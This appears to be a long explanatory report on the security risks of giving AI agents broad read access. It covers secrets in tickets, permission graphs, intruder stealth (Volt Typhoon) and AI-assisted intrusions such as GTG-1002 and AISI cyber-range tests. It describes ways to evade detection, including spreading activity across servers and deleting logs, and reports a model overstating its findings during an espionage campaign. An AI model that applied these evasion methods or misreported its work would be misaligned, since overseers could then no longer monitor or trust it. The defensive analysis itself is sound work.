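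Intruders with broader access could find more secrets, and the Drift campaign offers a rough comparison. At the software company Elastic, the intruder could not reach Salesforce records but may have had read-only access to a single mailbox through Drift's email connection. Elastic found a small number of messages there with potentially valid credentials. At Cloudflare, the intruder could read the text of support cases, which contained 104 tokens. The companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of broader access, but the difference is what one would expect if broader access exposes more secrets. Elastic's case also shows that even one mailbox can contain credentials that could give an intruder further access.

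The number of records that expose a secret is the number of readable records multiplied by the share that contain one. If 10,000 tickets are readable and GitGuardian's figure of 6.1% applies, 610 of them contain a secret. Cutting either the number of readable tickets or the share with secrets by 90% leaves 61, and cutting both leaves about six. Even six may be too many, since an intruder may need only one secret that works.

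Limiting read access also protects the information itself, which was Midnight Blizzard's initial target and which no amount of password hygiene would have protected. Replacing secrets still helps after a theft. Cloudflare could make 104 stolen tokens useless in a few days, but narrowing Drift's permissions at that stage would have done nothing about the copies the intruder already had.

An administrator can narrow an application's access in one place, and after its own breach Microsoft advised limiting applications to the specific mailboxes they need. Keeping secrets out of records, however, depends on every employee and, as Cloudflare found, on every customer who writes in for help.

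The objection also leaves out the identities the intruders used to read the data. SpecterOps, a security company that studies how one system gives access to another, argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that customers who enabled Drift had in effect extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, and that most of them probably saw only an approved app. Stored secrets also played a part at Salesloft, which kept deployment credentials in GitHub, so its cloud environment was only as safe as its GitHub account. At Microsoft, the weak point was a test application that still had access after any obvious need for it had passed. Such leftover access seems to be common. Help Net Security's *Secrets are leaking everywhere, and bots are to blame* reports Entro's finding that 62% of the non-human identities it examined in Amazon's cloud had been inactive for 90 days.

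A company that installs an AI agent can decide on the first day which mailboxes and tickets the agent may read, but it is unlikely to know then how many working passwords they contain.

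## How many small permissions add up

Many small permissions can together give an agent access to powerful accounts or sensitive information. Most simply, the chance that an agent can read at least one working password rises quickly with the number of sources it can reach. A company can estimate this chance without knowing which records contain one. An agent may also be able to reach a powerful account through a chain of ordinary permissions, or learn something sensitive by combining records that are harmless separately.

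### The chance of at least one stepping stone

Suppose an agent can read n sources, such as mailboxes, folders or chat channels, and each source has probability p of containing a stepping stone. If the sources are independent, the probability that none of them contains a stepping stone is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Readable sources (n) | Chance per source (p) | Chance of at least one stepping stone |
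|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 22% |

These values of p are illustrative, but a rough check is possible. GitGuardian found secrets in 6.1% of Jira tickets. It also examined 33,185 unique secrets that malware had collected from developers' machines and build servers in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, and at least 3,760 of them (11%) still worked. If the same share applied to the tickets, about 0.7% of tickets would contain a working secret, which is close to the 0.5% in the table. But tickets and developers' machines may differ a lot, and some working secrets only give access to things that whoever reads the ticket could already reach.

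Under this formula, a very broad permission has to be cut heavily before the chance falls much. Halving the sources from 500 to 250 lowers the chance only from 92% to 71%, and the company would have to cut them to 138 to bring it just below 50%. Cutting the sources tenfold, to 50, lowers it to about 22%, as does cutting p tenfold.

Independence is the weakest assumption here because secrets cluster. Some teams handle more of them than others, and people copy them. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, about 30% of machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. Each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine.

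The formula's answer can be too high if stepping stones cluster. Suppose the 500 sources fall into 100 groups of five, and in each group either all five contain a stepping stone or none does. Each source still has a 0.5% chance, and the average number of stepping stones is still 2.5. But there are now only 100 independent chances, so the probability of at least one stepping stone is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, rather than 92%.

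Clustering can also make the estimate too low for a particular agent. If an agent works for the team that sets up servers, perhaps 5% of its sources contain a stepping stone, and 20 sources then give a 64% chance of at least one. A company-wide average is a poor guide in either case. An intruder who knows where secrets tend to cluster would also start reading there, and so may quickly find a stepping stone within reach.

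### Permissions as a graph

The value of a stepping stone depends on where it leads. Security teams study this by drawing permissions as a graph whose nodes are accounts, computers and groups. An arrow from one node to another, called an edge, means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. Node B is reachable from node A if a chain of edges leads from A to B.

Take a small company in which a trainee and an engineer both belong to a group called Testers. Testers can administer a test server. The company's administrator stays logged in to that server, so whoever controls it can act as the administrator. The graph has five nodes and four edges:

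- Trainee → Testers
- Engineer → Testers
- Testers → Test server
- Test server → Administrator

A review of the trainee's permissions would show only membership of a testing group, yet the trainee can reach the administrator account in three steps. Counting every pair in which the second node is reachable from the first, the graph contains nine connections. Removing a single edge breaks several of them:

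| Edge removed | Connections broken | What can still reach the administrator account | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee → Testers | 3 | Engineer, Testers, test server | The trainee can't do testing |
| Testers → Test server | 6 | Test server | Testers can't manage their own server |
| Test server → Administrator | 4 | Nothing | The administrator must log in elsewhere |

Removing the second edge breaks the most connections, but the testers probably need it. Removing the last one cuts off the administrator account completely and disrupts very little. That is easy to see in a graph this small, but a large company's graph has millions of edges.

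### Heat-ray and the identity snowball

In *Heat-ray* (2009), the Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon studied such a graph for a large, unnamed organization. They were worried about what they called an identity snowball attack, in which an intruder who controls one machine uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, then repeats the process from each of those.

Their data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes (197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups) and about 4.5 million edges. About 82% of the edges linked accounts to the groups they belonged to, and the rest represented logins and administrative rights. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to, and counted how many others an intruder could reach from each. The count exceeded 1,000 for 981 of the starting machines.

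That figure assumes people keep logging in to the same machines. The researchers also tried an assumption much more favorable to the defender, that no login would recur and that each was useful to an intruder only at the moment it happened. An intruder starting from the median machine in a sample of 100 could still reach over 700 others within a day.

Heat-ray is a program that finds edges worth removing. It approximates a "sparsest cut", which is the set of removals that causes the least disruption to people's work per pair of machines separated. Nobody could set a disruption value by hand for each of millions of edges, so the program starts by giving every edge the same value and makes 900 proposals, some of which cover whole groups of edges. An administrator accepts some and rejects others, and a machine learning model uses those decisions to re-estimate the values before the next round.

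In the first round, 78 changes reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. The researchers attribute the drop to nine of those changes, which removed administrative rights that very large groups, including some with thousands of accounts, held on some machines. After ten rounds, 41 dangerous starting machines remained, 96% fewer than at the start. By then the program had proposed 9,000 changes and the researchers had accepted 1,745. The whole exercise took less than three hours.

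They compared this with simpler rules that an administrator might follow:

| Approach | Machines, out of 1,000, from which an intruder could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let each powerful account log in to only one machine | Over 776 |
| Remove administrative rights from 167 groups, chosen by members times machines | Over 503 |
| Both rules together | Over 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

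The combined rules are the fairest comparison, because Heat-ray's changes also affected both groups and logins. The rules rank each group or account separately, so the rankings can't reflect whether a removal leaves another route open.

The 96% is a reduction in routes through a model of one organization, not the share of attacks prevented. The researchers judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organization's administrators, and then recalculated the graph. Every edge in the graph represents control, so the starting figure of 981 in 1,000 doesn't apply to an agent that can only read. Such an agent enters the graph only when it reads a working credential. What it can reach then depends on the account's position in the graph, so a password for an obscure test account can give it more access than a manager's password.

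### How defenders use these graphs now

Most large companies manage their Windows accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, and defenders can turn its records into a graph. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes this as standard industry practice. Defenders sort accounts and machines into tiers, with the most powerful in "Tier 0", and try to block every path to it from lower tiers. But Ngo cites a finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

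The usual tool is BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps. It finds the shortest path from a chosen starting point to the top administrator account, and intruders use it as well as defenders. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, a 2021 paper on choosing which edges to block, assumes that an intruder knows which edges the defender has blocked and takes the shortest remaining path, because a shorter path takes less time and has fewer steps that can fail.

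Blocking an edge means revoking the access or monitoring it, and a company may have to audit the edge first to see who depends on it. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) also points out that choosing the best edges to block is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. The paper's algorithms address this by exploiting regularities in how Active Directory networks are built.

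SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts these graphs with the ordinary access review, which lists what each identity can use but not which other identities it could take over. The company reports finding networks in which every ordinary user had been an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody had noticed because the users never used that access. SpecterOps sells tools for finding such paths, so its examples are better evidence that these networks exist than of how common they are.

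A graph contains only the edges that someone thought to model. Heat-ray's graph had four kinds of edge and left out software flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator on the same machine. BloodHound covered only Active Directory when it appeared in 2016. It now also covers Microsoft's cloud identities, but in 2025 SpecterOps was still working to add two of Microsoft's device management systems. No tool can include an edge for a flaw that nobody has discovered. A password pasted into a support ticket also creates an edge, but the company's directory doesn't record it.

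The edges also change during the day as people log in and out, but Ngo notes that most existing models treat the graph as fixed. A path on the graph is therefore a good reason to act, but the lack of one is weak evidence that an account is safe.

### Records that reveal more together

Some sensitive facts don't appear in any single record. Suppose a catering order lists a cake for 30 people on Thursday, a calendar shows a meeting room booked that afternoon, and a staff list shows that one employee turns 60 that day. None of these records is secret, but an assistant that can read all three could work out that colleagues are planning a surprise party, and might mention it to the wrong person.

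Database researchers have studied this problem for decades. They use "inference" for deducing unauthorized information from data a user is allowed to see, and "aggregation" for cases where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the research in a 1996 technical report for the US National Computer Security Center. Sometimes the sensitive part is the link between different kinds of data, such as an employee's name and salary. A database designer can store that link in a separate table with tighter permissions.

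Aggregation is harder to control when the sensitivity comes from the number of similar records. The traditional example, which the survey takes from Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the whole book is classified. One remedy is to divide the data. If there are 1,000 records and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive, the designer can split them into ten blocks of 100 and let each user read at most three blocks. This prevents people from seeing some records they legitimately need, and it fails if users share what they have read.

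Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, proposed tracking what each user had already seen and refusing any request that would take the user past a threshold. Their method worked only for single-table databases and simple queries. Checking the logs afterwards is another option, but Ashby and colleagues warn that a determined adversary can avoid detection by gathering data slowly.

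According to the survey, rules of this kind are a compromise. They let someone look up any entry in a telephone book but not all of them, because treating every entry as secret would make ordinary work too difficult. This does seem odd, and some researchers thought such rules were fundamentally unsound. A company that lets an agent read everything because each document is harmless has given up even the limit on the total.

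Broad access matters a great deal because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of records. Twenty records make 190 pairs, while 500 make 124,750. Nearly all of those pairs reveal nothing, and a person would be unlikely to compare them all, but an AI model can read quickly enough to compare far more of them. The findings can help an intruder choose targets. In another of the survey's examples, a single circuit outage isn't sensitive, but a list of all current outages could show that the whole network temporarily depends on one link.

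Sensitivity labels, such as "General" or "Highly Confidential", don't solve this. When Microsoft's Copilot writes something based on several labelled files, it applies the highest-priority label among them. A summary of three files labelled "General" is therefore also labelled "General", even if the files together reveal something more sensitive. Ashby and colleagues describe work by Lin that defines an aggregation problem as one where the real sensitivity of a set differs from the highest label among its members.

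Lin's remedy, like removing an edge from a graph, breaks up sensitive combinations by raising the labels on a few records. Suppose there are ten records and the sensitive combinations are ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH. Raising the labels on A and F breaks all four combinations and leaves the other eight records open. Similarly, hiding the catering order might be enough to protect the surprise party. But somebody has to list the sensitive combinations first, which is feasible for a small database but not for a company's entire mail and documents.

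An alternative is to rely on AI models to notice dangerous combinations themselves, but several privacy benchmarks don't measure this ability. *InferPriv* (2026) points out that they check only whether a model discloses a sensitive fact directly, and miss facts that a recipient could infer from cues.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested combinations of data that were not sensitive alone. They gave several AI agents separate tables and had an attacking model question the agents one at a time. In one scenario, an attacker could combine tables of customers' names, purchases and insurance claims to infer that a named customer was probably checking for an undiagnosed heart problem. Across 119 scenarios, two of the three models tested blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries when they only reasoned before answering. The researchers gave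 the attacker a correct plan in advance, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to an average one.

Asking each agent to estimate what the questioner already knew and might want to learn raised the share of sensitive queries blocked to 89–97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. Letting the agents share their histories and giving each a veto struck a better balance, blocking 86–90% of sensitive queries while 66–70% of harmless tasks still succeeded. That defence depends on dividing the data among agents that can refuse one another's requests, because a single agent with permission to read every table can connect the data by itself.

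## How intruders stay unnoticed while they advance

An intruder who finds a working password or a path to a powerful account still has to use it without being noticed. Many do this by logging in with real accounts and using administrators' everyday tools. Each action, by itself, usually looks like something an employee might have done.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, is probably the best public example. China denies involvement. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies published CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and that there were signs it had kept access to some of their networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the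 group was preparing to disrupt operational technology (equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water) in a crisis or war with the United States. To do that, it would have to keep its access until the crisis came.

According to CISA, the group studied each organization's security measures, key IT staff and normal user behavior before entering. Once inside, it sought administrator credentials and used them to move between machines. It explored with tools already on the network, which security teams call "living off the land", and rarely ran malicious software, so antivirus programs had little to find. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

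In one case the group also copied records of successful logins, apparently to study users' habits. Intruders can learn from security logs what normal behaviour looks like, which is a reason to be careful about letting an AI agent read them.

Once it had working accounts, the group did little except look around. It returned to the same organizations over several years to check and renew its access. In one network it probably copied the central database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years. Passwords change, so even a patient intruder has to come back occasionally, and each visit gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

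Later research shows that the visits can be short. *Silent Train* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, draws on three years of tracking the group, during which the team notified hundreds of victims. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that sessions averaged about four hours. An intruder who made one such visit a month for five years would be active for 240 hours, or about 0.5% of the time.

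The group connected through chains of hijacked home routers and other devices. Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026) explains that the group used each chain to enter one target and then discarded it, so blocking known addresses would have helped little, as with Midnight Blizzard. In April, the US National Security Agency and its partners warned that several China-linked groups now hide behind such networks (NSA, 2026).

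The 2024 advisory described a group that mostly looked around and maintained its access. But the lead researcher at Black Lotus Labs told Zetter that the group had also taken documents about military operations and network structure. The researcher thought the group was combining espionage with preparation for a conflict.

Nobody knows how much of this access remains. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, from February 2026, the head of the industrial security firm Dragos said that the group was still very active and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". The NSA had been more optimistic, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. Dragos has an interest in the gloomier view because it sells security to utilities, but the October findings fit that view better. Both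 could be partly right if officials removed the group wherever they found it. The US government is also planning for intrusions that get through. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that CISA wanted operators to be able to isolate vital systems and keep them running during an attack.

The Volt Typhoon case is good evidence of how long an intruder can stay hidden, but it provides little evidence of what one could achieve by reading alone, because the group sought administrator rights early.

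### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the company investigated in 2025:

| Group of cases | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All investigations | 14 days (median) |
| The victim found the intrusion (52% of cases) | 9 days (median) |
| An outside organization reported it (34%) | 25 days (median) |
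| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor | 393 days (average) |

In the remaining 14% of cases, the intruders announced themselves. They did so in 44% of ransomware cases, in which criminals lock or steal data and then demand payment.

The overall median time from intrusion to discovery was 11 days in 2024 and, according to SecurityWeek, 146 days in 2015. Some of that fall is surely good news for defenders, but a criminal who sends a ransom note after a week also lowers the median, without the defender having noticed anything.

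A median doesn't show how long the longest cases last, because it depends only on the middle of the list. Suppose five intrusions last 2, 5, 14, 60 and 1,825 days. The median is 14 days, even though one intruder stayed for five years. If defenders had caught that intruder after 90 days, the median would still be 14 days, while the average would fall from 381 days to 34. A company worried about spies should therefore pay more attention to the 122 days than to the 14.

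Dwell time figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. When investigators uncover an old intrusion, it enters that year's figures and can raise the median, so a rising median may partly reflect better detection. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers are perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI agent that goes wrong, because the company gave them their accounts and expects them to log in.

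### Why some hurry and others wait

Other intruders move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to lateral movement, averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025 and was 27 seconds in the fastest case. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

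These figures are compatible with Mandiant's, because an intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then stay for a year. But we can't subtract one from the other to find how long defenders have, because CrowdStrike's figure is an average for criminals only and Mandiant's overall figure is a median for all kinds of intruder.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group gaining access and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, so if an analyst leaves a minor alert until the afternoon, the intrusion behind it may already be serious.

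Some intruders don't need lateral movement. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an employee's account to stealing data in under five minutes. The account already had access to the company's online applications, so the group could reach sensitive data without moving to another system or gaining more privileges.

Kutscher attributes the difference in pace to the intruders' aims, because criminals want an immediate effect while spies want lasting access. These aims lead to different behaviour because each action may give the intruder useful information but also risks discovery. If the chance of discovery is q, the access is worth V to the intruder, and the information is worth g, the action is worthwhile when g is greater than q × V.

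Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a 1% chance of exposing the intruder. A spy agency that values its continued access at $10 million should run the search only if it expects the results to be worth more than $100,000. A criminal who plans to demand a $500,000 ransom tonight risks only that payment, so the threshold is $5,000. The criminal will run many searches that the agency would skip. The agency will also tend to stop searching once it has answered its most useful questions, which fits Volt Typhoon's long quiet periods.

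Waiting is also risky, because an administrator might replace a machine or review an old account on any day. For an intruder to have an even chance of lasting five years, the daily chance of discovery has to be below 0.04%. A criminal whose methods set off alerts faces a much higher daily risk, and is safer finishing before anyone responds.

Volt Typhoon's risk of being detected was not necessarily this low everywhere. Even if the daily chance were 0.2%, about five times higher, around 26 of every 1,000 intrusions would last five years by luck, and record durations come from such cases. The victims' defences also matter, and CISA notes that some victims were small organizations with limited security.

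### What central logging changes

When every system keeps its own logs, an intruder can avoid notice by spreading their work across many systems. Suppose each server raises an alert after ten unusual searches in a day, and an intruder runs four on each of 25 servers. No server raises an alert, although the intruder has run 100 searches. If the company collects the logs in one place and counts the searches by account, all 100 appear together.

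Comparing logs across servers prevents an intruder from resetting the count of searches by moving to a fresh server. Each additional search makes discovery more likely, so the intruder has to settle for less information or accept more risk. Comparison can also reveal conflicts that no single log contains. For example, an employee's logins in Hawaii and Texas each look normal separately, but would be hard to explain if they happened within ten minutes of each other.

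Storing logs centrally also protects the evidence. Volt Typhoon selectively deleted log entries, which is much less effective if each system has already sent a copy elsewhere. Mandiant recommends sending logs to central storage immediately and raising an alert if a system unexpectedly stops sending them. That alert could expose an intruder who stops the logs to avoid being noticed.

Intruders can also stay longer than a company keeps its logs. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, but the BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average. By the time such a company discovers an intrusion of that length, it has lost the logs from the first 303 days, including any record of how the intruder got in. If companies keep logs for longer, investigators can search old records once they know what to look for, as they did after SolarWinds.

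Logs help only if someone examines them, and comparing more events also produces more false alarms. Dragos's chief executive told The Record that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, but many water utilities will probably never be able to. Some equipment falls outside normal monitoring, which is one reason spies favour devices at the edge of a network.

### Where agents differ from intruders

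An AI agent also acts with valid credentials, and in some ways its activity is harder to judge than an intruder's. An agent may work at any hour and open thousands of files for a legitimate task, so a 3 a.m. login is weak evidence of misuse, and a high file count may be too. In the calculation above, each extra read then has almost no chance of leading to discovery, so nearly any information is worth collecting.

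CrowdStrike reports that AI agents trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate humans do. A lead is only something to check, and analysts who see many harmless leads from agents may start to dismiss them.

The company can record what an agent is supposed to be doing, which gives it a large advantage that it doesn't have against an outside intruder. It can save the request that started the task and every tool call, meaning each time the agent uses another program, for example to search mail or open a file. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize the travel policy and the agent opens 40 engineers' mailboxes. The mail system's log would show only an authorized account reading mail, but anyone who compared it with the request would see that the task didn't call for opening those mailboxes. If an intruder read the same mailboxes through an employee's account, the company would have no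 request to compare the activity with and would have to guess its purpose.

A company can also compare the agent's own record with the records kept by the systems the agent uses. If the mail system shows that the agent's account opened 500 messages and the agent's record shows 20, somebody else may be using its credentials. An ordinary employee's account usually has no second record.

These advantages depend on what the company records. The agent mustn't be able to edit the record, for the same reason that an intruder shouldn't be able to delete logs. In a prompt injection, the original request may look innocent, so the company also needs a record of the text the agent read during the task. Mandiant advises security teams to learn how their AI tools normally behave and to watch for unusual prompts.

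A vague task makes the comparison much weaker. An agent asked to find out why sales fell could have a plausible reason to read almost anything. A full record would also collect in one place much of what the agent has read, so the company would have to restrict which people and other agents could search it.

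## What intruders have used AI for after getting in

Intruders have traditionally had to spend a lot of time choosing targets. A SolarWinds operator could read a network's name in a moment, but sorting through thousands of stolen emails or customer records, or learning the layout of an unfamiliar network, takes far longer. If AI can do this work, a small group could examine much more material and follow up on more of what it finds. Most of the evidence that AI can do it comes from AI companies' accounts of how people misused their models and from tests on simulated networks.

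### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

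The human operators chose the organizations, deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and left most of the rest to it. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. Claude triaged systems and data inside victims' networks with little human direction. In one successful case, it mapped the internal network and picked out high-value systems such as databases. At a technology company, it searched the databases, identified proprietary information and sorted the results by intelligence value.

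The account gives two examples of how Claude and humans divided the work. Finding a way into a network and looking around inside took 1–4 hours of Claude's work and 2–10 minutes of a human's. Extracting and sorting the contents of a database took 2–6 hours of Claude's work and 5–20 minutes of a human's. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and likewise the longest, the human share of the time was about 3–5%. That is less than the 10–20% estimated for the whole campaign, probably because the examples leave out work such as choosing which organizations to attack.

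The operators made the riskiest decisions themselves. They approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper access, and the final choice of data to take. Claude could therefore search at length between approvals. It also kept detailed notes, which made it easier for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted.

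Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which offset some of the labour it saved. Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking is still much less work than reading everything. Suppose a model reads 10,000 stolen documents and flags 100 as valuable. At one minute per document, a person would need about 167 hours to read them all. Checking the 100 flagged ones for five minutes each would take a little over eight hours, and if half were worthless, the intruder would still have 50 valuable documents. This wouldn't reveal valuable documents that the model had missed, but an intruder who needs only one good lead may not mind. False claims about passwords are more of a problem, since the simplest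 way to check a password is to try it, and a failed login can alert the defender.

The 80–90% figure is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic based it on the volume and timing of requests to Claude and could see only the activity on Claude. Its records would not include any work that the operators did by hand or with another company's model.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

GTG-1002 was exceptional, so it is weak evidence of how intruders usually use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

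They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm, so an account with no known victim can still score highly. It therefore measures how worrying an account was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

Most of the 832 users were still preparing for attacks. About 69% used AI to develop tools, usually malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. More than half used it to help collect data from compromised machines, though that figure may include people who only asked for a program to collect the data.

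Intruders' use of AI changed somewhat during the year. Account discovery, or finding out what accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves. Automated removal of data rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. Intruders usually look for accounts after they have a foothold, so these changes are consistent with more of them using AI inside networks. But the changes are small, and could have come from a shift in which users Anthropic caught.

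The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose much more, from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this increase too.

Lateral movement was the clearest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 users who sought help with it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues explain that these users were acting inside a live network with AI, while most of the others were using it to prepare. Some of the difference is probably built into the score, because helping someone move through a victim's network contributes more to the harm than helping write a phishing email. Lateral movement is still a useful warning sign for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first.

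The number of techniques was a much weaker guide to the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage after another. ATT&CK has no entry for this, or for a model choosing targets by itself, so the 13,873 observations can't show how often AI did the triage.

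The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of intruders, or even of banned accounts. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily and did little to hide their purpose. Intruders who run open models on their own computers don't appear. The true share of intruders who use AI for lateral movement could be well above or below 6.5%.

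### Stolen tokens and stolen mail

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operations that continued after the initial break-in. In one, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft's cloud identity service, covering more than 40 corporate tenants (a tenant is an organization's separate area within a cloud service). AI agents did nearly all of the work in the operation, which took about 34 hours.

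CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* shortens this to 2,100 tokens across 40 tenants, but the original counts sets of tokens, and a set can contain more than one token.

The group obtained about one set of tokens a minute, but that rate is a poor measure of what AI added, because the tokens came from a store of login sessions, which can be copied quickly however many organizations it covers. AI probably saved more time working out how an unfamiliar system was organized. Anthropic notes that operators of this kind often don't understand the networks they have entered and leave the details to the model. The number of tokens also shows only how much access the group obtained, not how many of the 40 or so tenants it went on to enter.

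In another intrusion, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

In a third case, Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage operation used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, the group that stole Microsoft's mail. The operation took mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. Microsoft suspected in 2024 that the group used stolen mail to choose its next targets. If so, AI would make searching that mail much faster, though people still made the individual targeting decisions in the operation Anthropic observed.

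Some intruders had also begun to automate the checking that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves. One group's system tested whether the access its agents reported worked before adding it to a report. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used separate agents to check the findings of different AI models. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14, probably a better rate than GTG-1002 achieved. But many of these organizations were probably less well defended than technology companies and government agencies.

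Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and chose them because they were notable, so they are good evidence of what intruders can do with AI but not of how many do it. They may also understate what is possible, because none of the intruders used the company's most capable models. In every case, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to profit from them.

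### Tests on simulated company networks

Real intrusions rarely show how far AI could get without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

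The institute's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used on each attempt, so every tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no plateau.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's test range. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion, which covered only small, weakly defended networks that the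 intruder had already entered.

The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A model starts with a network connection but no credentials, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

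| Range | Model | Successful runs | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, no responders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection, no responders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection, no responders |

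GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it. Twelve successes in 12 runs is a strong result, though a model with a 78% success rate would achieve it in about one of every 20 sets of 12 runs.

According to Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost about $10 or $11 an hour, far less than a skilled human intruder would. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, probably refers to the fastest run.

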